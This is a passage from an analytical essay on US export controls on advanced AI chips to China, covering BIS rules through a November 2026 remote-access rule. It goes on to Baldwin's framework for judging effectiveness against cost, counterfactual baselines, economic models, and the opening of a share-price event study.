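# The effectiveness and efficiency of chip export controls: costs to firms and the counterfactual problem

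## What the chip controls restrict, and what they are meant to do

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced computer chips and the machines, components and software needed to make them. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers install by the thousand to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The restrictions began in 2019 with individual Chinese companies. Since October 2022 they have applied to the whole country, and since November 2026 they have also covered Chinese customers who rent American chips in data centers outside China.

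People who study these controls ask whether they are effective, meaning that they achieve their aims, and whether they are efficient, meaning that the benefits justify the losses. A control can achieve its aim and still be inefficient if it leads to too great a loss of sales, research or goodwill among allies. It can also fail but do little harm, if the foreign customer soon finds another supplier and the American seller finds another customer. Effectiveness is hard to judge because it requires a comparison with a China that never faced the controls, which nobody can observe. Whether efficiency can be judged separately depends in part on what the controls forbid and what they are for.

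### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. Most of them require an exporter to apply for a licence rather than banning the export outright, and BIS decides each application under a policy announced in advance. That policy may be a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", which means BIS may well approve. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the policy, without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

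Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, groups the controls relevant to chips by whether they apply to a product, a buyer or a military use. The main control on buyers is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. Controls on products set technical limits, and the central measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Multiplying 1,979 by eight gives its TPP of 15,832.

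Designers can get around a numerical limit by building a chip that falls just below it. Partly for that reason, BIS changed its criteria in October 2023. It stopped using the speed of the connections between chips and adopted "performance density", roughly the computing performance for a given area of chip. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it also created a category of weaker chips that sellers may export only after notifying the bureau.

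The foreign direct product rule is meant to keep factories abroad from supplying the same goods. It places a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if the maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce it. A Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) may need a licence from Washington to ship a chip to a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States. Every high-end chip has some such American link, so the rule gives BIS power over the entire supply. Steinfeld counts eight versions of the rule, most of them issued after 2018. Firms may have very little warning because, as he notes, BIS can put a company on the Entity List without first inviting public comment. He adds that courts tend to defer to the executive on such matters.

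### From Huawei to the AI Diffusion Rule

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, on the Entity List. It had listed ZTE, a smaller rival, in 2016 for re-exporting goods to Iran, and it gave a similar reason for listing Huawei. The purpose soon widened. In August 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to cover items from any country that would end up in Huawei's products. In December 2020 it listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and announced a presumption of denial for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometers or below (smaller figures denote more advanced generations). Steinfeld regards the SMIC listing as the most explicit statement until then that Chinese access to advanced chips was itself a threat to national security.

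The rules of October 7, 2022 extended controls from individual Chinese companies to China as a whole. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. Steinfeld describes the result as effectively an embargo. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which introduced the new performance measure, and a companion rule on equipment. BIS extended licensing to about 40 countries through which chips might reach China, and added machines to the control list, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. In December 2024 it listed more than 140 further organisations, controlled high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), and claimed jurisdiction over a wide range of foreign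 chipmaking equipment with any American content.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied licensing worldwide. It divided countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Eighteen allies could buy freely. Exports to Macau and to 23 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and partner governments were protesting against the rule at the time, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS refused no sales under the national caps, so any costs they caused must have come from preparation and uncertainty.

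### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could still rent the advanced chips they were barred from buying. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, and data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

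BIS closed much of this route with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule has been in force since November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review converts the threshold into 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. This is low compared with the Diffusion Rule, which would have let exporters ship more than twice as much to a single customer each year without a licence, although that allowance applied to shipments and the new threshold applies to access.

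The rule depends largely on what the exporter "knows". The exporter must obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center will not or cannot supply these checks, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing power used only to rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media companies do.

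The rule also requires exporters to have a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a raised risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, according to a summary in National Law Review (2026). The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. It still applies the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips worldwide.

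The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now holds that these words always covered a data center in which a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it advises firms that broke the requirement to report themselves. Many companies had read the text differently. Anyone assessing the 2023 rule has to choose between these readings, because under BIS's reading much of the rental trade was evasion and enforcement was weak, while under the companies' reading the trade was lawful and the rule had a gap.

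The legal basis of the new rule is also insecure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation, and that the bill has not become law. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to announce this about its own rule, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign of a split within the government.

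### What officials want from the controls

The oldest aim is to keep American technology out of the Chinese military. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, defended this aim in October 2024. He saw no sense in selling advanced technology to countries that could use it for military advantage, but he also saw no sense in cutting trade to almost nothing, as in the Cold War (Medill on the Hill, *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls*, 2024).

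A broader aim is to slow China's chip industry and its AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security described part of its December 2024 rule as meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. Lawyers at Holland & Knight (2024) connected the same rule to the military applications of such chips, which would make slowing the industry a means to the first aim. But a government might also want to hold back Chinese AI for commercial reasons, or because it cannot tell in advance which civilian systems will have military uses.

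Sullivan set out the most ambitious aim in September 2022, three weeks before the first countrywide rules. The United States had previously sought to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024) calls this an explicit departure from the earlier premise. The idea has outlasted the administration that introduced it. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the November rule as protecting America's lead in the AI race.

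These aims call for different measurements. Checking the first means finding out whether particular military users have obtained particular chips. The second is a matter of degree and concerns only China. A lead depends on both China and the United States. A control that set Chinese firms back by a year would leave the lead unchanged if it also cost American firms the revenue for research that would have carried them a year further. A lead "as large as possible" also has no point at which officials could say they had achieved it.

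Whether the chip controls worked can depend on which aim they are judged by, as the rental trade shows. Before November 2026, Chinese AI companies could not lawfully import Nvidia's best GPUs, but they rented more and more of them from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. Suppose that only commercial developers used those machines. The control then achieved its military aim, because the chips stayed out of China, a foreign operator could cut a customer off, and no weapons laboratory used them. But it largely failed to slow Chinese AI, because developers got the computing power they wanted, though with more trouble. The supposition is open to doubt, since a company can bring home a model that it trained in Malaysia and an army can run a copy of it, but the two verdicts would differ even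 if everyone accepted it.

Steinfeld's verdict is similarly mixed. Sullivan had also said that controls could "impose costs on adversaries", and Steinfeld thinks the damage to China's chip industry achieves that goal. But he judges the controls counterproductive for American security in many ways, because they give Chinese firms and the Chinese state more reason to build their own chip industry.

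### Who bears the costs

When Chinese customers rent chips in a Malaysian data center, its operator still has to buy the GPUs, very often from Nvidia, so controls that leave this option open cost Nvidia less than tighter ones would. The rules on finished chips most visibly hurt chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD. Makers of chipmaking equipment lose orders from Chinese factories and the work of installing and maintaining machines they have already sold. Steinfeld reports that within days of the October 2022 rules, American suppliers stopped installing machines in Chinese plants and withdrew their staff.

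Firms that sell chip-design software are exposed in much the same way. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2024) stressed that all these businesses depend heavily on foreign customers. Overseas markets account for more than 80% of US semiconductor sales, and only the pharmaceutical and biotechnology industry spends a larger share of its sales on research. The trade association has an interest in emphasizing these figures, and they cover all foreign customers, not just Chinese ones. But they explain why the industry equates lost sales with lost research.

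The foreign direct product rule puts some of the burden on companies in allied countries. Foundries and packaging firms must now check where a chip's designer is based and who owns that company. Designers outside Taiwan and a list of allied countries cannot qualify as "authorized" designers. Holland & Knight singles out Israel, whose advanced-chip designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Data center operators in Southeast Asia could lose tenants.

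Customers face higher prices, worse products or delays. Most of them are Chinese, and whether the harm to them is intended or a side effect depends on the control's aim. Some are American, such as Apple, which put on hold a plan to buy memory chips from China after the October 2022 rules.

The government has to employ people to review licence applications, read the monthly reports and pursue smugglers. It also loses goodwill abroad. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence rules among the penalties the department may impose on them.

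## Whether efficiency can be judged apart from effectiveness

Someone who knows only what a chip control costs cannot say whether the cost was too high, so its efficiency cannot be fully judged apart from its effectiveness. The costs themselves can be estimated separately. Accountants can estimate cancelled orders and the wages of compliance staff without knowing anything about the state of Chinese AI. Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, treats ineffectiveness against security risks and cost to the economy as separate ways in which American export control policy could go wrong. Some narrower judgements about efficiency are possible without knowing how effective the controls are, and the older literature on economic sanctions helps to identify them.

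### Baldwin's two questions

During the 1990s governments imposed economic sanctions more and more often, while many scholars who studied sanctions doubted that they were useful. David Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999), suggested that the two groups were answering different questions. Scholars asked whether sanctions "work", usually meaning whether the target changes its policy. Officials had to decide whether to use sanctions, so they also needed to know what sanctions would cost and what the alternatives were. One well-known database gave sanctions a success rate of 35%, which many writers called low. Baldwin asked what they were comparing it with, because a policy with a poor record may still be the best one available.

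A measure that will probably fail may therefore still be worth using if every alternative would do worse. If a measure costs too much, using it may be a mistake even when it is sure to succeed. A sound decision can also turn out badly, because outcomes depend partly on events that no official controls.

Baldwin calls the questions of whether a measure works and whether to use it separable but related. He says that the decision to use a measure depends in part on how likely it is to achieve its goals, but he denies that answering one question automatically answers the other. Neither proof that the chip controls had slowed China nor a complete account of their costs would be enough to show that they were worthwhile, and Baldwin offers no way to judge that from only one of the two.

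Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, extended the argument to every instrument of foreign policy, including war. He divides the success of a measure into five parts, because governments, unlike businesses, have no common currency in which to add everything up:

- Effectiveness is how far the measure achieves its goals. It depends on the range of issues the measure affects, how strongly it affects them, and how many people or countries it reaches.
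- Costs to the user include the business that its firms forgo.
- Costs to the target count in the measure's favour.
- Stakes for the user are the importance of the goal. A small contribution to winning a world war may be worth more than the release of one political prisoner.
- Stakes for the target indicate how hard the task is, since a country with much to lose will resist. Baldwin compares this to competitive diving, in which judges give more credit for a harder dive.

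A single measure of the chip controls' effectiveness can leave out much of this list. The controls might affect weapons design, commercial AI and chip manufacturing to very different degrees. The last item on the list also matters, because the Chinese government has a great deal at stake in its chip industry. Slowing that industry by a few months could be a considerable achievement, even if the same delay in a neglected industry would not be.

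### Costs as part of success, and Pape's objection

Baldwin counts the user's costs as part of success because "success" means a favourable outcome, and an outcome with ruinous costs is not favourable. A surgeon who amputates a leg to remove a wart from a toe has not succeeded, and a company that sells a million widgets at a loss has done worse than one that sells two at a profit. By "success" he therefore means the value of the effect minus its cost. Most of the writers he criticises, and most participants in the chip debate, use the word for effectiveness alone, so two people can agree on every fact about the controls and still disagree about whether they are a success.

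The political scientist Robert Pape, who argued in the 1990s that sanctions hardly ever work, objected to counting the target's costs. If a target refuses to give in, he wrote, its suffering "does not turn failure into success". Baldwin replies with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A gunman buys a bullet, but his intended victim buys a bulletproof vest, so the bullet kills nobody. The gunman wasted his money if the vest was cheap, but he made a splendid investment if it was expensive, because his victim had to pay for it. He should describe what he accomplished as imposing a cost, not as a failed attempt to kill.

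Schelling's answer is convincing only if the gunman meant to impose a cost. Otherwise, anyone whose measure fails can claim that the damage it did was its purpose. Baldwin recognizes this danger elsewhere. He notes that politicians announce modest goals so that they can claim victory later, and he tells scholars to judge a measure by the goals its makers really had. Schelling's answer is fair for the chip controls, since Sullivan did name imposing costs on adversaries as one of the things export controls could do.

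The Chinese chip industry is also an unusual sort of vest, because it makes products that its owners can sell, perhaps in competition with the American firms that used to supply China. The money and engineers' time that China has to spend on replacing American chips and machines are a cost in Schelling's sense, but an expense that the United States counts as a gain in one year may have become a Chinese asset ten years later. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that an earlier American control led Chinese firms to do more research, and they want strategic models of controls to allow for such responses.

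Pape also defended partial knowledge, arguing that it helps a policymaker to learn that an instrument is rarely effective, whatever else remains unknown. Baldwin replied that a little knowledge can be dangerous. He accepted that not every study can cover effects, costs and alternatives together, but he wanted those that leave something out to carry a warning, like the one on a cigarette packet, that policy based on them could be hazardous. Pape seems right that a partial finding can rule some things out. A measure that has no effect can be rejected without knowing exactly what it costs. Baldwin is right about the more usual case, where the effect is small or uncertain. His warning applies equally to studies of cost. A figure for the sales that American chip firms lost in China is as incomplete as Pape's success rate, and readers are just as likely to mistake it for an overall judgment of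 the policy.

### The cost term needs a counterfactual too

Baldwin gives no formula, but a simple one captures most of his account:

Net value = V(E1 − E0) − (C1 − C0)

E1 is the outcome with the control and E0 is the outcome without it, on a scale where higher is better. The right scale depends on the control's aim, and here it is the number of months by which the United States leads China in AI. V is the dollar value of one more month of lead. C1 is what American firms, workers and taxpayers lose with the control in force, and C0 is what they would have lost without it. The control's effectiveness is E1 − E0, and V corresponds to Baldwin's stakes for the user. Costs to China count only to the extent that they change the lead. If imposing those costs is an aim in its own right, the calculation needs another term.

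C0, like E0, cannot be observed, though discussions of cost often assume that company accounts show what a control cost. Suppose that an American chip designer sells $10 billion worth of chips to China in the year before a control and $4 billion in the year after. Its accounts show a $6 billion fall in sales, which is C1, regardless of what would have happened without the control. If the Chinese government would have persuaded customers to move $3 billion of their orders to Chinese suppliers anyway, C0 is $3 billion and the control cost the firm only $3 billion in sales. But if an AI boom would have raised Chinese orders to $15 billion, C0 is minus $5 billion, because sales would have risen by that amount, and the control cost the firm $11 billion in sales.

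Even a correct figure for lost sales overstates the loss. A firm that does not sell a chip also saves the cost of making it, and if factories are at full capacity, it may sell the same chip to another buyer. The salaries of licensing officers and compliance staff come closest to being directly observable costs, but firms would have needed some of those people for older controls.

The two baselines also have to match, because both depend on the same forecast of Chinese demand. The control kept more computing power out of China if China would otherwise have bought $15 billion worth of chips than if it would have bought $7 billion worth. An analyst who assumes strong demand when estimating costs must therefore also assume it when estimating the effect. The analyst can still consistently claim that a control cost a great deal and achieved little, but only by arguing that China lost $11 billion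 worth of American chips and then obtained nearly as much computing power from domestic makers, smugglers or rented machines.

"Without the control" can mean several things. Baldwin's example is the partial grain embargo that the United States imposed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Some critics said Washington should have done nothing, but that would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record, an agreed sale of 25 million tons in 1980. For the rules of October 2022, the alternative could be a world with no chip controls, or one in which BIS went on listing individual companies. Both the effect and the cost of the countrywide rules look larger against the first. Baldwin adds that the proper comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, not with conditions on the day of the decision, so the $10 billion of sales in the year before the control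 is the wrong baseline.

### Comparing two designs

Officials seldom choose between a control and nothing. More often they choose between two versions of a control, and the unobservable world without controls then matters less. Let E1 and C1 stand for the outcome and cost of a narrow control, and E2 and C2 for those of a broad one. Each has a net value measured against the same E0 and C0. When one net value is subtracted from the other, the baselines cancel:

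Advantage of the broad control = V(E2 − E1) − (C2 − C1)

This still holds if the tenth month of lead is worth more than the twentieth, as long as the value of a given lead does not depend on how the country gained it.

The baseline does not cancel if the analyst divides effect by cost, a common measure of efficiency. Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead under the narrow control and a 15-month lead under the broad one, and the controls cost $10 billion and $20 billion more, respectively, than having no control.

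| | Narrow control | Broad control |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with the control in force | 12 months | 15 months |
| Cost compared with no control | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Months gained per $10 billion, if the lead without controls would be 6 months | 6 | 4.5 |
| Months gained per $10 billion, if the lead without controls would be 10 months | 2 | 2.5 |

The narrow control gives better value for money if the United States would have led by 6 months without controls, and the broad one does if it would have led by 10. Comparing the two controls directly avoids the need to know that lead. The broad control adds 3 more months than the narrow one and costs $10 billion more, so it is better whenever an extra month is worth more than about $3.3 billion.

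A control can be better than another and still not be worth having. Suppose each month of lead is worth $4 billion, which puts the broad control ahead of the narrow one by $2 billion. If the United States would have led by 11 months without any control, the broad control adds 4 months, worth $16 billion, at a cost of $20 billion. The narrow control adds one month, worth $4 billion, at a cost of $10 billion. The broad control is still $2 billion better, but having no control would be better than either.

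Baldwin borrows a stricter rule for such comparisons from Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions. Simon held that a costly option that does a lot should be compared with a cheap option that does little plus whatever the resources saved could achieve, rather than with the cheap option alone. In the example, the narrow control saves $10 billion. If spending that sum on American research would add 4 months to the lead, the narrow control plus the research gives a lead of 16 months, compared with 15 for the broad control. Nobody has to put a price on a month of lead to compare them, because both options are measured in months.

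A similar proposal, published in Lawfare in 2026, would combine export controls with an equally ambitious industrial policy. Simon's rule is difficult to apply here, however, because his administrator controls the money that a cheaper option saves, while the savings from a narrower chip control go mostly to Nvidia and other firms, which may spend them on research or hand them to shareholders. The government would have to tax those savings or find the research budget elsewhere.

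The larger difficulty is that only one design is ever in force. If the government adopts the broad control, E1 and C1 become counterfactuals, just as E0 and C0 were. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, so nobody knows how many more chips its national caps would have kept from Chinese users than the rules that stayed in force, or how much more they would have cost. Analysts also cannot simply compare the years under one rule with the years under the next, because Chinese chipmakers and American models improved in the meantime. Comparing designs is easier only because they share most of their features. Estimating the effect of a changed licence exemption requires much less speculation than estimating how China would have developed with no controls since 2019.

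### Three judgements that do not need a verdict

Suppose a control on chips sent to foreign data centers costs the United States $12 billion a year. Of that, $9 billion is profit that firms lose on chips that would have served Chinese users, and $2 billion is the cost of paperwork and delays. Firms lose the remaining $1 billion because they fear breaking the rules and so abandon lawful sales to customers with no connection to China. Suppose also that nobody knows whether the control has slowed Chinese AI.

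If monthly reports from trusted customers would keep the same chips from Chinese users as individual licences do, and would cut paperwork costs from $2 billion to $500 million, the government should prefer the reports. They would save $1.5 billion whether denying those chips matters a lot or not at all.

The two designs may not be exactly as effective as each other, because cheaper checks may catch fewer smugglers. Whether they do is a question about effectiveness, though a small one. If the reporting system let another 20,000 chips through, the government would have to ask what 20,000 chips in Chinese hands are worth, and would again need V. The judgement is most secure where the two designs differ only in a procedure that doesn't affect who gets the chips, such as having to submit the same form to two offices.

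The $1 billion in abandoned sales seems even simpler to judge, since giving up those sales denies the target country nothing. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a study published by the US Census Bureau, found costs of this kind after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms became less likely to export the restricted goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. When an American company loses the sale of a machine to Brazil, that does not weaken Russia unless the Brazilian buyer would have passed the machine on.

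A cost that adds no denial may still have been unavoidable. A company may need its sales to Russia to pay for an export department that also serves Brazil, in which case any effective ban on the Russian sales would have caused the losses in Brazil too. Firms that retreat from lawful business also sometimes drop doubtful customers, some of whom would have diverted the goods. To call the $1 billion waste, an analyst has to describe a control that would have avoided it without letting more chips reach China, which again means comparing two designs that achieve the same denial.

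A break-even calculation takes the cost as given and works out how large the effect must be to justify it. If a month of lead is worth $4 billion, a control that costs $12 billion has to add at least 3 months. If the government had avoided the $1.5 billion in paperwork and the $1 billion in lost lawful sales, the remaining $9.5 billion would require a little under 2.4 months. The effect can be an average over uncertain outcomes, so a one-in-four chance of adding a year also counts as 3 months. Someone confident that the control added no more than a month can reject it without a precise estimate, and someone confident that it added at least six can accept it. Everyone in between would need to estimate the effect only well enough to tell whether it reaches 3 months.

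Efficiency cannot be judged without V, the value of a month of lead, which nobody observes. One way to estimate it is from what governments already do. Alekseev's *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* models dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and finds that the best export tax on such a good balances its military importance against the economic harm the tax does. Applied to a potential conflict between the United States and China, the model implies that policymakers value winning at 2.5 times America's annual output.

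If that is the value of certain victory over certain defeat, a control that cost 0.05% of a year's output would break even by raising the chance of winning by only 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Almost any chip control could pass this test, and no available evidence could show whether it had. Using the figure to defend existing policy is also circular, because the figure is derived by assuming that governments have weighed security against consumption correctly, which is what a critic of the controls disputes.

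### When lost revenue reduces the lead

All three judgements treat costs and effects as separate. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep particular chips from the Chinese military, since Nvidia's lost profits do not help the military obtain them. But if the aim is to preserve a lead over China, costs and effects are connected, because lost profits can reduce research funding and so shorten the lead.

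If the control slows China by s months and the lost revenue slows the United States by r months, the lead grows by s − r months and the net value of the control becomes V(s − r) − (C1 − C0). At a cost of $12 billion and a value of $4 billion per month of lead, the control has to add 3 months to the lead to break even. If the lost revenue also sets American firms back by 2 months, the control has to slow China by 5 months.

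A tighter control can achieve less when effectiveness is measured by the US lead over China. Suppose that a narrow control slows China by 4 months and the United States by 1, while a broad control slows China by 6 months and the United States by 4. The narrow control adds 3 months to the lead, and the broad one adds only 2. The broad control is therefore less effective as well as more expensive, though an analyst who looked only at China would call it more effective.

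Some research gives reason to take this possibility seriously. In a trade model by Ma, Wang and Zhu, firms choose how much research to do, and knowledge spreads between countries through trade. American export controls slow technical progress in both countries in this model, because China learns less from abroad and American firms spend less on research. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, also projects that American chip research would fall if all chip sales to China stopped. Neither result shows that the American lead would shrink, because that depends on which country slows down more.

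This complication matters least when comparing designs with equal denial. If two controls slow China equally, the cheaper one is still better, and its advantage grows if firms put some of the savings into research. The cost that adds no denial becomes more serious, because it may also reduce the lead. The break-even calculation is affected most. It was useful because it required no knowledge of the effect, but it now needs a figure for r. To supply one, an analyst must answer three further counterfactual questions: how much revenue firms lost, how much of it they would have spent on research, and how far that research would have advanced American AI.

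Analysts can also count the same money twice. A company that loses $1 billion in profit before research costs might respond by cutting its research budget by $300 million. Its shareholders are then $700 million worse off, and the country loses whatever the research would have produced. Adding the full $1 billion to the value of the lost research counts $300 million both as profit and as research.

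### Models in which harm to firms can benefit the country

An export control that harms American companies may still benefit the United States. Economists have modelled two ways this could happen. In one, the country accepts lower income in exchange for security. In the other, national income rises even though some American firms lose.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) includes security in the government's objective. It models a hegemon, a country that can coordinate threats across many trading and financial relationships, for instance by threatening to cut off both bank payments and semiconductors. The hegemon's government maximises the sum of two terms. The first is the satisfaction that a representative consumer gets from consumption. This consumer owns all domestic firms, so each dollar of lost profit leaves a dollar less to spend. The second term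 covers aims outside economics, such as national security, and depends on which industries buy which inputs from whom. For example, a foreign company's research may lower this term if a hostile army uses the results.

The companies that trade with one another ignore such effects. Kooi uses the term "national security externality" for the gap: a chip exporter receives the revenue from a sale but does not bear the military consequences. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, the government closes the gap by taxing particular purchases and handing the revenue back, so that the tax works as a limit on quantity. For a domestic firm, ignoring a term for the pressure that keeps the firm in the arrangement, the best tax on an input is

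Tax = harm from one more unit of the input ÷ value to the consumer of one more dollar

The limit reduces the firm's profit, but the country gains as long as the harm it avoids is worth more than the lost profit. This is in effect the rule, which Baldwin also states, that an instrument should be used until its marginal benefit falls to its marginal cost.

The conclusion depends on demanding assumptions. The model assumes that the government knows how much harm each transaction does and how trade will rearrange itself after a restriction, and that it acts for the consumer rather than a favoured industry. It also assumes that foreign firms comply with the government's demands because losing access to the hegemon's network would cost them more. The main version of the model has only one hegemon, although the United States and China might both qualify. The hegemon's best policy is also not the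 best one for the world, which loses from the distortions the hegemon introduces in its own favour.

Above all, the model assumes that security has value but does not measure how much, so it takes V as given. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* describes a model in which firms license technology across borders and political rivalry makes the licensee more likely to break the contract. In this model, if governments care only about consumption, the United States has no reason to impose export controls on China. Any case for the controls has to come from the weight that governments place on national security.

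Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, leave out security and ask whether the United States could become richer by making foreign producers less productive, which they call sabotage. They start from a standard model with two countries, Home and Foreign, in which each good comes from whichever country can make it more cheaply. Home chooses a few goods that Foreign exports and reduces Foreign's productivity in making them.

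If the reduction is small, Foreign keeps making the goods and Home's consumers pay more for them. If it is so large that Foreign can no longer compete, production moves to Home. The extra demand for Home's workers raises their wages relative to Foreign's, so an hour of work at Home buys more imports. Industries in which Home was only just competitive cannot afford the higher wages and lose out to imports. Consumers also pay more for the sabotaged goods, because Home makes them less efficiently than Foreign used to. Home gains if the improvement in wages outweighs the loss of efficiency.

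Whether Home gains depends on how far it lags behind Foreign in the goods it picks. Suppose two identical countries each make half of all goods, which are ranked from 0 (where Home has the greatest advantage) to 1 (where Foreign does). Suppose also that the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade responds to relative costs, is 4. Sabotaging 1% of goods then raises Home's income by about 0.40% through wages. For goods near 0.6, which Home can make almost as cheaply as Foreign, the efficiency loss is about 0.10%, so Home's net gain is 0.30%. For goods near 0.9, the efficiency loss is about 0.55%, so Home has a net loss of 0.15%.

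For semiconductors, Liu and colleagues use figures in which the United States imports 57% of its chips. They find that partial sabotage would lower American income and comprehensive sabotage would raise it. If trade responds strongly to costs, though, even comprehensive sabotage would do less for American income than a little help to foreign producers would.

This is a weak argument for the actual controls. The model assumes that sabotage costs nothing and that Foreign does not retaliate. Competition holds every firm's profit at zero, so the model leaves out the profits that Nvidia and the equipment makers say they are losing in China. It also assumes that workers move freely into the industries that return and that firms do not learn from experience. "Foreign" stands for the entire rest of the world, whereas China has about 22% of the global chip market. A control that disabled only Chinese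 factories would leave producers in Taiwan and South Korea free to take over their orders. It seems closer to the partial sabotage that makes Americans poorer.

Both models are also static in that the target does not spend years preparing for the next restriction. Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, let technology accumulate through research. They find that a country can gain by influencing what its rival chooses to develop, even if private firms on both sides already allocate their research efficiently. In their model, the government influences foreign research partly by committing to future policy.

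Commitment can also mean promising restraint. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models countries that protect themselves against a hegemon's pressure by relying on it less. The hegemon can then do better by committing to coerce less, because more countries stay in its network and its power lasts longer. BIS would struggle to make such a promise credible, since it can always revise its licensing policy, as it did for the H200.

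## Share prices and supplier records: the New York Fed study

Any estimate of a control's cost needs a figure for what firms would have earned without it. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, estimated that figure for American firms whose Chinese customers BIS had blacklisted. They compared the firms' share prices with those expected from general market movements, and their sales, staff and bank loans with those of similar firms that had no blacklisted customer. The paper, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report revised in February 2025, is the source of a widely quoted estimate that export controls cost American suppliers $130 billion in market value.

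### Matching blacklisted customers to American suppliers

The authors went through federal regulations by hand and recorded every Chinese organisation that BIS had placed on any of three lists: the Entity List; the Military End User List, which names organisations that might pass goods to a military; and the milder Unverified List, which names buyers whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check. Excluding aliases, they counted 732 Chinese entities, made up of 497 companies and 235 universities or other institutions.

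They then searched for these entities in FactSet Revere, a commercial database of which companies supply which. FactSet compiles it from company filings, investor presentations, press releases and news reports. Only 92 of the 732 entities had identifiable suppliers. Those 92 had 358 suppliers between them, of which 176 were trading with them around the time of the listing. The study has share prices for 156 of the 176. Some of these suppliers had several blacklisted customers, and BIS sometimes listed subsidiaries of one customer at different times, so the 156 suppliers faced 250 listings, or "events", between 2010 and 2022.

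The 640 missing entities are probably less of a problem than it looks, because many are universities, which tend to buy less than a company like Huawei. But the database depends on what companies disclose, so it is likely to miss small sales and those that neither side wanted to publicise.

### How to compute an abnormal return

When BIS lists a customer, the supplier's shares may fall simply because the whole market is falling that day. An event study therefore subtracts the return that the shares would normally have earned. In its simplest form:

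Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. Analysts estimate both from trading days well before the event.

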